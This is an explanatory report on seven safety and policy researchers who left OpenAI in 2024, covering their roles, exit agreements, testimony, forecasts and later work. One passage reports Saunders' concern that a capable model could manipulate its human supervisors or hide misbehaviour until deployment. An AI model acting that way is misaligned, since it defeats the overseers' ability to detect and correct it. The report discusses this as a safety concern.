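# Seven safety and policy departures from OpenAI in 2024: stated reasons and later posts

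## Who were the seven people, and what did they do at OpenAI?

OpenAI is the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Its founders announced it as a nonprofit in December 2015, and it became one of the handful of frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. In 2024 it lost many of the people who worked on the safety of those models and on policy for more advanced ones, including William Saunders, Daniel Kokotajlo, John Schulman, Miles Brundage, Lilian Weng, Richard Ngo and Rosie Campbell. Their jobs varied more than the news coverage sometimes suggested. Schulman co-founded the company and helped build ChatGPT, while Brundage advised its executives and board.

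Much of their work concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI). In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and gave its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Saunders put the definition more plainly to a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), describing systems that could act on their own over long periods and do most of the jobs that people do. The charter's definition was current when the seven left, though Altman's 2026 statement of company principles gives AGI less prominence, as heise online reported in *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

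Alignment is research on making AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Saunders told the senators why he thought existing methods would stop working as models became more capable. Human supervisors train a model by rewarding it when it appears to do the right thing. A sufficiently capable model might find new ways to manipulate its supervisors, or hide its misbehaviour until the company had deployed it.

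### The firing and return of Sam Altman

A nonprofit board governed OpenAI, and a "capped-profit" structure limited what investors could earn. On its page *Our vision for the future of AGI*, the company credited this structure with driving its commitment to safety. In November 2023 the board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid". Greg Brockman, the president, resigned in response. More than 700 of the 770 employees signed a letter calling for Altman's return, and Brundage was among the first to sign, according to The Obsolete Newsletter's *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*.

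Altman returned within days of being fired. *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) attributes his return to pressure from investors and employees. New directors with backgrounds in technology and business replaced most of those who had removed him, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, lost his board seat for his part in the firing.

People still disagree about why Altman was fired. Gulf News' *New committee will spend 90 days evaluating the safeguards* reported that he and Sutskever had clashed over how fast to develop products and what to do about possible harms. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to fire him, said in May 2024 that Altman had misled the board "on multiple occasions" about safety processes. After Altman returned, a law firm examined the dismissal. The Decoder wrote that the firm had exonerated him, but that is the outlet's own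 summary.

### How OpenAI divided the work

Superalignment is the team most people associate with the departures. OpenAI created it in July 2023 and set it a four-year target for finding ways to control AI systems smarter than people. Sutskever led it with Jan Leike, who had run the existing alignment team. Most of that team moved to Superalignment, as Leike said in a post quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The new team had about 20 people by late 2023, according to an interview with Leike cited in *OpenAI exodus*, an account of the departures.

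OpenAI had also promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured up to July 2023. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that the team never got close to that much. One of them said there was never a clear way to calculate the share, so nobody knew whether it meant 20% every year for four years or a much smaller amount, mostly at the end. After Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned some of its members, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI sets up safety committee as it starts training new model* (2024).

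In a note on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, Saunders described three years of work at OpenAI, beginning on its earlier alignment team in 2021. The first project was in scalable oversight, the supervision of systems whose output people cannot easily check. The team had language models critique other models' answers to help spot mistakes. Saunders then turned an idea of Nick Cammarata's into a method for having a language model explain the features inside a language model, meaning the internal signals that respond to particular kinds of text. Saunders was later promoted to manage four people who studied how such features behave in context. They released their software, the "transformer debugger", as open source.

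Safety Systems, which Weng headed, worked on the safety of the models that OpenAI releases to users. Johannes Heidecke took over from her in 2024. According to The Next Web, Heidecke's work included model alignment, reward systems based on written rules, and evaluations for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI has since merged its safety and research teams under a single vice president. Another team, Preparedness, assessed models for catastrophic risks under Aleksander Madry. The Obsolete Newsletter reports that OpenAI moved Madry out of that role in July 2024 and gave the duties to another team.

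Schulman co-led the team responsible for post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. He was better known for this work than for safety research. He co-founded OpenAI in 2015, shortly after a doctorate at Berkeley on reinforcement learning, the training method in which a system learns from rewards. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman joins rival LLM developer Anthropic* (2024), he later played a key role in building ChatGPT.

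Brundage oversaw most of the policy work. He started as a research scientist on the Policy team, became Head of Policy Research, and ended as Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he explains that the AGI Readiness team advised on whether OpenAI was ready to manage increasingly powerful AI and whether the rest of the world was, including through regulation of OpenAI itself. The team included an economic research group until shortly before OpenAI disbanded the team in October 2024.

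Some of this work directly affected products. Brundage says the two teams he headed started OpenAI's external red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave before its release, and led the work on the first several system cards, which describe a model's risks and test results. The teams also published on regulating frontier AI and on compute governance, which means using control over AI chips to advance policy goals.

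Campbell started on the product side, joining OpenAI in mid-2021 to help set up safety policies and processes for the API, which other companies use to build on OpenAI's models. She then moved to Policy Research and worked closely with Brundage on tests for dangerous capabilities, the governance of AI agents, and the possibility of digital sentience. In her last job at OpenAI, she led the Policy Frontiers team, according to PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*.

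Ngo and Kokotajlo were governance researchers, which at OpenAI meant studying how companies and governments should make decisions about advanced AI. The boundary between "governance" and "policy" seems to have been loose. Ngo reported to Brundage, according to Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*. Gizmodo's *Daniel Kokotajlo* places Kokotajlo on the governance team, but he signed an August 2024 letter to California politicians as a former "Member of Policy Staff" (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024). Ngo had also done technical safety research at Google DeepMind before joining OpenAI in 2021. He co-wrote a well-known paper, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*.

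Kokotajlo later told a reporter about the plan he and colleagues had in 2022. The industry would evaluate the long-term risks of AGI, and companies would commit voluntarily to what they would do when a model crossed a dangerous threshold. Legislators could then use the results as a template.

### The exits in order

| Person | Left in 2024 | Team | Last job | Time at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
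| William Saunders | 15 February | Superalignment | Member of Technical Staff, managing a team of four | Three years |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | April, by the 18th | Governance | Governance researcher | About two years |
| John Schulman | Early August (announced) | Alignment science and post-training | Head of Alignment Science, co-lead of post-training | Almost nine years |
| Miles Brundage | 25 October | AGI Readiness | Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness | Over six years |
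| Lilian Weng | November (announced the week before Ngo) | Safety Systems | Vice president of research and safety | About seven years |
| Richard Ngo | 13 November (announced) | Governance, under Brundage | Governance researcher | About three years |
| Rosie Campbell | End of November | Policy research | Lead of Policy Frontiers | Almost three and a half years |

Several of these dates are when the person announced their departure, and their last working day may have been later. For example, Fortune (2024) reported that Brundage announced his exit on a Wednesday and left that Friday.

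Apart from its leaders, Sutskever and Leike, only Saunders was on the Superalignment team, and he resigned three months before they did. Even so, all of these departures are commonly attributed to the team's collapse. The confusion dates back to at least 15 May 2024, the day after Sutskever and Leike announced their exits, when the AI critic Gary Marcus posted that they, Kokotajlo and Saunders had all departed "over the last week or so". *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024) reproduced the post, but its own text gives the correct order, with Saunders leaving earlier in the year and Kokotajlo in April.

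Schulman is hard to classify because he was in charge of alignment research when he left but had spent most of his nine years at the company on other things. On 28 May 2024 OpenAI (2024) listed him as Head of Alignment Science among the members of a new Safety and Security Committee. Gulf News called this a "new title" and reported that the dissolved Superalignment team's work would continue under him, while a company spokesperson described it to CIO Dive as an "expanded role". Sutskever and Leike had announced their departures on 14 May, so Schulman must have taken over their research in the two weeks after that. He held the post for less than three months.

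Weng sat on the same committee, which had 90 days to review OpenAI's safeguards and make recommendations to the board. By the end of November, both she and Schulman had resigned from OpenAI. The company turned the committee into an independent oversight committee of the board, chaired by the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, according to its *Update on safety and security practices*. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and former employee, would join the committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026).

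### How much of the safety staff left

The best-known figure for the scale of the departures comes from Kokotajlo, who told Goldman in August 2024 that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on issues related to AGI safety and only about 16 remained (*Exodus at OpenAI*, 2024). Roughly 14 people, or 47%, had therefore left, which the headline described as "nearly half". The Obsolete Newsletter later repeated the figure as "more than half", which is wrong because that would have required about 16 departures.

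How Kokotajlo counted is less clear. The only criterion in Goldman's article is "issues related to AGI safety". The article names ten of the people who left, including Schulman, Sutskever and Leike, but doesn't list the original thirty. It is also unclear whether Kokotajlo counted himself or anyone OpenAI had hired in the meantime. He had been gone for four months by then, although he still had friends doing AGI safety work at the company.

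The category is also hard to define. Kokotajlo acknowledged that some former Superalignment researchers had moved to other teams where they could continue similar projects. His count excluded people who worked on the safety of existing models, so it does not show how many people at OpenAI worked on safety of any kind.

His starting figure of 30 is plausible. If Superalignment had about 20 people in late 2023, the remaining ten or so could have been governance researchers and others with similar concerns. That doesn't confirm the more important figure, the 16 who stayed, and *OpenAI exodus* had already noted that nobody had a full list of the people such a count should include. His count is best read as an informed estimate by one former employee who was openly critical of the company.

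OpenAI neither confirmed the numbers nor offered its own. In a statement that Fortune added to the article a day after publication, a spokesperson said the company was proud of its record on the capability and safety of its models, was confident in its "scientific approach" to risk, and agreed that "rigorous debate" about the risks was crucial. Goldman also reported that AI researchers such as Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun thought at the time that AGI was decades away and that the safety community exaggerated its dangers. On that view, losing 14 safety specialists would matter little, even if Kokotajlo's count was correct.

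Meanwhile, OpenAI's total staff grew from 770 at the time of Altman's firing to 1,700 by October 2024, according to the Obsolete Newsletter. Dividing Kokotajlo's estimates of AGI safety staff by these totals gives a drop from about 4% of employees to about 1%, though the estimates and totals come from slightly different dates.

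## Why did Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders leave, and what have they done since?

Saunders and Kokotajlo left two months apart, and both had stopped trusting OpenAI to handle AGI. Kokotajlo gave this reason right away, posting in April 2024 that he had quit OpenAI after "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". The next month he told Vox that he had joined hoping OpenAI would become more careful as AGI approached, but had gradually lost trust in its leaders.

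Kokotajlo was more specific in August, when he told Fortune that OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI and not ready to "handle all that entails". The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI* also reported his complaint of a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on the risks of AGI. He said the communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what the company considered fit to publish. As a governance researcher, he was complaining about his own job as well as the company's direction.

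Saunders took longer to explain why he left. When he posted about leaving, someone asked why, and he replied "no comment". He first discussed it publicly on 7 June, in the Center for Humane Technology's podcast episode *Former OpenAI Engineer William Saunders on Silence* (2024). By then OpenAI had released most former staff from their promises not to criticise it, and Saunders had signed an open letter on the right to speak about AI risks. The order of events suggests but doesn't prove that the exit agreement had kept him quiet.

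Saunders gave his best-known explanation in July, on another podcast. He said he used to ask himself whether OpenAI was on the path of the Apollo program or the Titanic. People called the Titanic unsinkable, and it sailed without enough lifeboats. Apollo had enough redundancy that NASA could bring the crew of Apollo 13 home after a serious failure. He thought OpenAI was putting new products first, and said "I really didn't want to end up working for the Titanic of AI". Business Insider pointed out that Apollo also had safety failures. According to Tangermann's *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth*, Saunders answered that every new technology carries risk, and that he wanted OpenAI to take "all possible reasonable steps" against it.

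### The exit agreement

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units, which entitle the holder to a share of future profits. For many employees, the units were worth more than their salary. Holders could sell them only in tender offers organised by the company.

Under the papers that employees signed on joining, anyone who left had 60 days to sign a "release of claims" or lose even their vested units. A release of claims is usually just a promise not to sue, and new employees seem to have given the condition little thought.

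They saw the release only when they resigned. OpenAI's exit papers (2024) show that it required departing employees to give up their legal claims against the company, including claims over whistleblowing. They also had to promise, with no end date, not to make disparaging statements to anyone "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". In return they kept their vested equity, which they had already earned.

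Another paragraph required them to keep the terms secret "now and forever" from everyone except their lawyer, tax adviser and immediate family, so people who signed couldn't publicly explain their silence. If OpenAI could show that a former employee had broken the agreement, it could take back the equity and recover its legal fees. The agreement let people give information to state and federal agencies, but not to journalists or the public.

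Vox also found two cases in which the documents expired after seven days, leaving less than the 60 days to decide, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*.

Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he stood to lose about $2 million, according to TIME. He put that at 85% of his family's net worth. Refusing preserved his right to criticise OpenAI, but the confidentiality agreement from when he joined still barred him from revealing its secrets.

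Vox published the story on 17 May 2024, three days after Sutskever and Leike announced their exits. Altman apologised on X. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that the clause should not have been in any of its documents. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

Within days, Vox had obtained more documents. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported that Altman and other executives had signed papers containing the threat to equity, and concluded that he probably did know about it. The signatures are good evidence that he approved the papers, but weaker evidence that he had read the clause or knew how staff were using it. The exit letter carries Jason Kwon's name as general counsel, so at least one senior executive was close to the process.

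On 23 May OpenAI told its former employees in writing that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, "regardless of whether you executed the agreement", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The company also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and stopped enforcing it against people who had already signed, except where both sides had promised not to disparage each other.

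Kokotajlo therefore kept his vested equity. Before 23 May, writers had reason to report that he had given it up, because he expected to lose it. The mistake also appears in some later accounts. For example, after *AI 2027* was published, an interviewer for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, introduced him as someone whose refusal had meant giving up millions of dollars.

Critics who kept their equity could still find that it had little value if OpenAI barred them from its tender offers, because nobody else could buy it. Senators asked OpenAI that summer whether it would give up the power to exclude them. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled vested equity, which didn't answer the question.

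### Going public

In early June 2024 Kokotajlo and Saunders joined other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems and have only weak obligations to share it. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help much, because they protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks in question were not yet subject to any law. Saunders later gave the full text to the Senate. It asked companies to commit to four principles:

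- They will not make or enforce agreements that ban criticism over risks, or punish critics through their vested equity.
- They will provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- They will support open criticism, and let staff raise concerns in public as long as trade secrets stay protected.
- They will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

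The principle on confidential information is the most demanding for companies, but the signatories qualified it. They accepted that if a company had an adequate anonymous process, employees should try it before going public.

The letter was stronger as an argument for protecting people who speak out than as evidence about OpenAI, since it contained little new about the company. Kokotajlo, one of its organisers, told a reporter that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to build AGI first. His one specific example concerned Microsoft, which some staff suspected of adding an updated GPT-4 to its Bing search engine before testing it properly. Microsoft denied this at the time. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted the lack of detail but said confidentiality agreements might explain it. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record on capable and safe systems.

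OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the risks of the most advanced AI models, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. In August, Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that they had resigned from the company because they "lost trust that it would safely, honestly, and responsibly develop its AI systems". They called its opposition to the bill a betrayal of its original plan to let risk assessments guide legislation. Kokotajlo said he was disappointed but not surprised. Newsom vetoed the bill at the end of September.

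Saunders made his most concrete claims under his own name on 17 September 2024, when he testified before a Senate subcommittee. The most serious was that, for long periods while he worked at OpenAI, vulnerabilities would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. He gave no dates and didn't claim that anyone had done it. Still, the claim is specific enough to check, and he had worked on those systems.

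He also thought it plausible that someone could build AGI in as little as three years, or by September 2027. He based this partly on an international computing competition he had trained for years to enter as a teenager. OpenAI's new o1 model had just gone from failing to qualify for it to a gold-medal result. OpenAI had also found through its own testing that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and Saunders credited the company with pioneering some of that testing. But he said that it had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigour, and that he saw a real risk of it missing dangerous abilities in later models.

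On preparedness, he told the senators that the Superalignment team had been working out how to control advanced AI "as we went along". He asked Congress for:

- a clear point of contact for employees with concerns, and legal protection for those who use it
- compulsory testing by outside parties before and after a model's release, with the results shared
- an independent oversight body and transparency rules, along the lines that Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed.

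The day before the hearing, OpenAI announced that its safety committee would become independent. Saunders told the senators that the company would say it was improving, but that he and others who had resigned doubted it would be ready in time.

### The former employees' brief in Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued it in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its nonprofit purpose. On 11 April 2025 the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig asked the court to accept a brief from twelve former employees, including Kokotajlo, Saunders, Ngo and Campbell. Fortune (2025) and NBC San Diego between them name the other eight as Steven Adler, Neil Chowdhury, Jacob Hilton, Gretchen Krueger, Todor Markov, Girish Sastry, Carroll Wainwright and Jeffrey Wu. Brundage, Schulman and Weng did not sign.

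The plan at the time would have made OpenAI's nonprofit, which controlled the company, a separate entity. The twelve argued that this would "breach the trust of employees, donors, and other stakeholders" who had joined or given money because of OpenAI's commitments. They had little to gain financially. Markov told Fortune that much of his savings was in OpenAI equity and that he would lose a lot of money if Musk won. If Kokotajlo still held his units, he was in a similar position.

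The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to accept the brief. She wrote that it made factual claims and didn't help with the legal questions she had to settle at that stage. Less than two weeks after the filing, Kokotajlo and several of the others signed an open letter against the restructuring, Fortune reported.

The case went to trial in 2026 and ended on 18 May without a ruling on the employees' argument. After three weeks of testimony, a nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, according to Michigan Public (2026). The limit was three years. The judge agreed and dismissed the case, and the jury never ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission (Fortune, 2026). Musk said he would appeal. The judge thought that would be difficult because the date the limit expired was a question of fact and the jury had plenty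 of evidence for its finding, according to Al Jazeera's *Elon Musk loses US lawsuit against OpenAI*.

### Saunders after OpenAI

Saunders kept doing technical research. In July 2024 he and colleagues published a paper on "circuits", the small parts of a neural network that researchers identify as responsible for a particular behaviour. Researchers score a circuit on how faithfully it reproduces what the whole model does. According to the FAR AI page *William Saunders*, he and his colleagues found that these scores depend partly on the researchers' choice of method, so published circuits may be less faithful than they look. That would make it harder to check a model's safety by looking inside it.

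In a comment on the Alignment Forum, Saunders also doubted safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. He thought one for advanced AI was unlikely ever to be as reliable as the physicists' calculation that the first atomic test would not ignite the atmosphere. He therefore thought companies would end up weighing the expected benefits of a release too, and he wanted them to use careful arguments instead of a chief executive's "vibes".

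He then joined METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do and reviews companies' safety claims. An earlier version of his METR staff page, *William Saunders*, listed him as a Member of Technical Staff, but by June 2026 it listed him as "Former Technical Staff" and no longer affiliated. Neither version gives dates or describes his work there, and no public record of either has turned up. A METR staff member has since included him in a list of safety researchers at Anthropic, but wrote the list from memory and expected about two of the names to be wrong. Without confirmation from Saunders or Anthropic, his current job is uncertain.

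### Kokotajlo's forecasts

In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a blog post, *What 2026 Looks Like*, that forecast AI's development year by year. It held up well enough that OpenAI hired him the following year, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten. Alexander is not a neutral judge, since he co-wrote the sequel. Kokotajlo had promised a sequel covering 2027 and beyond, but his job limited what he could say publicly. After leaving, he founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, to write it.

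The result was *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). They drew on trends, expert feedback, Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI and wargames, in which people act out the decisions of companies and governments. They wrote the scenario one period at a time, each following from the last, then discarded the draft and started again. In the story, AI fully automates coding and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. In one ending the developers slow down, and in the other they race. The central prediction is that superhuman AI will change the world more over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did. About a million people visited the website in the first few weeks.

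Many readers took the title *AI 2027* as a firm prediction. In November 2025 the team added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI, but that their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to arrive, were somewhat later. The most likely year can come before the median when a forecast has a long tail of later dates, but readers could easily miss this because the title names a single year.

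The more technical dispute is about how to use past progress to predict the date of full automation. The project's forecasting model relied on METR's "time horizon", which measures the length of coding tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. The horizon has been doubling regularly. If each doubling takes less time than the one before, full automation arrives much sooner than if the pace stays constant, and it is unclear from the data which is right. It is also unclear how long the horizon must be for full automation.

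Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, conceded in August that the method had "huge weaknesses" on both points. They added a method based on company revenue and another, which they preferred, based on how much AI speeds up software engineers. The preferred method tracks the gain in speed over working without AI. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, the gain is 0.5, and doubling that gain makes them twice as fast as they would be without AI. They estimate how long a doubling takes and extend the trend to the point where a company would rather lose its human engineers than its AI. This avoids the argument over time horizons, but it still assumes that a short trend will continue.

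The team also checked the scenario against events. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this to about 75% in July, after more data came in. They were grading their own forecast, but they published a result that counted against it.

Their forecast dates have moved both later and earlier. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automation of coding was late 2029 around the start of 2026, and by April he had moved it to mid-2028.

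The largest change came on 10 November 2026. METR had just reviewed Anthropic's account of the risks from automating AI research and estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate. It guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the speed-up. From these figures, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which Kokotajlo co-wrote, calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7. That put actual progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had given this less than a 4% chance.

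All of them now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo, the most aggressive forecaster of the group, had previously put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

METR's estimate influenced them most, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The team published quickly and warned of possible errors. Their case also draws on other data. Extending Anthropic's own figures on how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027, and extending self-reported productivity gains gives mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027. These dates differ by more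 than a year, but even the latest is earlier than Kokotajlo's old forecast.

Kokotajlo's work has moved from prediction towards policy. In 2025 he and his co-authors said that *AI 2027* was not a recommendation. In July 2026 they published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal for delaying superintelligence. Kokotajlo, now executive director of the AI Futures Project, defended it on a podcast listed in Lawfare's *Latest in Podcasts and Multimedia*. He testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, according to the project. By November he and his colleagues were calling for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement, because they thought no company was on course to align the systems they now expected within about a year.

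## Why did Miles Brundage, Richard Ngo and Rosie Campbell leave, and where did they go?

Brundage announced his resignation on 23 October 2024 and told colleagues in the same message that OpenAI was splitting up his AGI Readiness team. Ngo, who reported to him, resigned three weeks later. Campbell left at the end of November and gave Brundage's departure and the end of the team among her reasons.

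The economic research group, led by Pamela Mishkin, moved under Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist. The remaining members of AGI Readiness went to other teams. Brundage was also working with Josh Achiam to hand some projects to Mission Alignment, a team Achiam was building. Fortune noted that Brundage did not say what the rest of the staff would do.

It is unclear whether OpenAI disbanded the team because Brundage was leaving. The economists were no longer part of it when he wrote, so the company may have started reorganising earlier.

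### Brundage's reasons

Brundage called advising OpenAI's executives and board "essentially my dream job". He gave several reasons for leaving and found it hard to say which mattered most.

One of Brundage's reasons for leaving was that he struggled to publish on all the topics he cared about, because OpenAI had become so prominent and reviewed its publications from so many angles. He thought some limits were reasonable in industry and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's rules, but he said that "for me the constraints have become too much". He also lacked time for research he thought was important.

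Kokotajlo had complained about the same limits two months earlier, in harsher terms. Both men worked on governance and policy, where a paper can easily embarrass an employer. Their agreement makes it more likely that the limits were a real problem in that work. Fortune noted that Altman had earlier criticised Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI.

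Brundage also wanted to be, and to seem, less biased. He had tried to be impartial about OpenAI but was sure he hadn't entirely managed it while working closely with people there every day. He thought outsiders were right to be suspicious of policy ideas from people with a financial interest in the industry.

Finally, he felt he had done much of what he came to do. He had told the executives and the board what he thought OpenAI needed to do and where the gaps were. He believed he could do more from outside the company to prepare the rest of the world, including by influencing how governments regulate OpenAI.

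In his parting message, Brundage encouraged colleagues to speak up. He told them that people almost always overestimate the risk of raising concerns, and that OpenAI would make bad decisions if its staff gave in to groupthink. He still thought most people who had the chance to work there should take it.

Some observers suspected that Brundage was holding back. Obsolete's *End of an Era* suggested that the timing might be related to OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit public benefit corporation. When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, Brundage said that its nonprofit status was part of what had attracted him, though he had come round to the change. The newsletter also suggested that he avoided harsh criticism because it might discourage other safety-minded people from joining. Neither theory has direct evidence. Brundage didn't give the restructuring as a reason, and he was not among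 the twelve former employees who later asked a court to hear their objections to it.

Brundage said OpenAI offered his next project funding, free use of its models and early access to new ones, with no right to review his work before publication. He appreciated the offer but hadn't decided whether to accept, because the support might make him less independent or appear to.

### What he meant by "ready for AGI"

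In the same post, Brundage wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world wasn't ready either. He added that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial.

Brundage also distinguished being ready now from being on track to be ready in time. Nobody had built AGI in October 2024, so a company could be unprepared and still on schedule. That depended on its safety culture, on regulation, and on how hard the safety problems turned out to be. He called recent additions to OpenAI's board a step in the right direction, but thought the remaining gaps were large enough that he would work on AI policy for the rest of his career.

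This is a milder judgement than Saunders's Senate testimony a month earlier, since Brundage left open whether OpenAI would be ready in time.

Brundage disliked the term AGI because it suggests a single threshold. He used "readiness" to mean the ability to develop, release and govern increasingly capable systems safely, securely and in a way that benefits people.

He had also changed his mind about forecasting. A few years earlier he had argued that predicting when particular AI capabilities would arrive wasn't necessarily a good use of time, since many sensible policies don't depend on the date. By 2024 he thought most policymakers wouldn't act unless the problem seemed urgent. People often dismiss warnings of urgency as hype when they come from an AI company, which was another reason to leave OpenAI.

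Brundage openly disagreed with Altman about racing China. Obsolete reported that Altman was among those arguing that democracies had to beat China to superhuman AI. Brundage expected Western countries to stay ahead, but thought a race would encourage companies to cut corners on safety and would raise the chance of an attack on Taiwan, which is central to the supply of AI chips. He wanted countries to cooperate, and saw that this would require companies to prove their systems were safe without giving away their secrets. He has since spent much of his time on how they could do that.

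### Ngo's and Campbell's messages

Ngo explained his departure to colleagues on 13 November, saying he had "a lot of unanswered questions about the events of the last twelve months", according to Transformer. He said these made it harder for him to trust that his work at OpenAI would benefit the world in the long term.

The twelve months began almost exactly when Altman was fired, and included the row over exit agreements and the collapse of the Superalignment team. Ngo's phrase could cover any of these.

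Ngo described OpenAI's mission as making AGI go well, and said he had gradually realised how much harder it was to contribute to the "go well" part. The work might be hard at any company, so this isn't necessarily an accusation. He said his concerns were not his only reason for leaving and he had "really enjoyed" his time there. He asked those who stayed to think clearly about "when and how decisions actually serve the mission".

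Campbell's reasons were more closely tied to Brundage's departure. She told colleagues on Slack that with him gone and the team dissolved, she could pursue the mission of safe and beneficial AGI more effectively elsewhere. She was glad OpenAI had supported her "slightly weird kind of policy research", which included work on digital sentience, but she no longer saw a place for it there.

She had also been unsettled by some of the changes over the previous year and by the loss of people who had shaped the company's culture. Obsolete looked at four papers that Brundage co-wrote in 2019 and 2020 and found that only five of the 29 authors then at OpenAI were still there, though it may have counted some people more than once.

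When she left, Campbell reminded her colleagues that the mission was not simply to "build AGI". She asked them to take seriously the possibility that OpenAI's approach to safety would not be enough for the much more powerful systems they expected within the decade, and urged them to "say true things even if they are inconvenient or hard to face".

### Independent research and AI welfare

When he resigned, Ngo planned to do "mostly-independent" research on AI governance and alignment. He later wrote, among other things, about what it means for a person or an AI system to have the right values. In comments on a forum for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, he discussed their habit of choosing "value-aligned" allies. His example was Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Ngo thought it plausible that Bankman-Fried sincerely shared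 most of the movement's stated principles. In Ngo's view, he lacked the ordinary ethics of the surrounding society, which the movement took for granted.

Ngo thinks this should affect which values developers try to give AI. A system could presumably follow written principles closely and still lack the unwritten norms that stop decent people from taking those principles too far.

Campbell took a break and then joined Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies AI consciousness and welfare, as managing director. AI welfare is the question of whether AI systems have interests that matter morally, and what would follow if they do. In *Rosie Campbell*, the Foresight Institute describes Eleos's aim as understanding and addressing the "potential moral status of AI systems".

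The job continues work she had begun at OpenAI. When she left, she listed questions she wanted to explore, including what to do about possible AI sentience and how to cooperate with AI systems that have something like goals or preferences. Before OpenAI, she had been head of safety-critical AI at the Partnership on AI and assistant director of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI.

She now mentors researchers through MATS, a training programme. The projects in MATS's *Rosie Campbell (Eleos)* give a sense of Eleos's priorities. Eleos wants to expand its empirical research and possibly invite proposals from others. It also wants to work more with frontier labs, which includes figuring out what influences them and where Eleos could be useful, and to explain the subject to outsiders without losing nuance.

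### AVERI and the case for outside audits

Brundage cofounded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a US nonprofit think tank, in 2025 and launched it publicly on 15 January 2026. He is its executive director. He writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute aims to make third-party audits of frontier AI effective and universal.

By its launch, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work, as Kahn reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). No single donor provides most of the money. One donor, the AI Underwriting Company, is an insurer that writes standards for AI and wants auditors to check that companies meet them, so it has a commercial interest in AVERI's success. Current and former employees of frontier labs have also donated, but no executives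 have.

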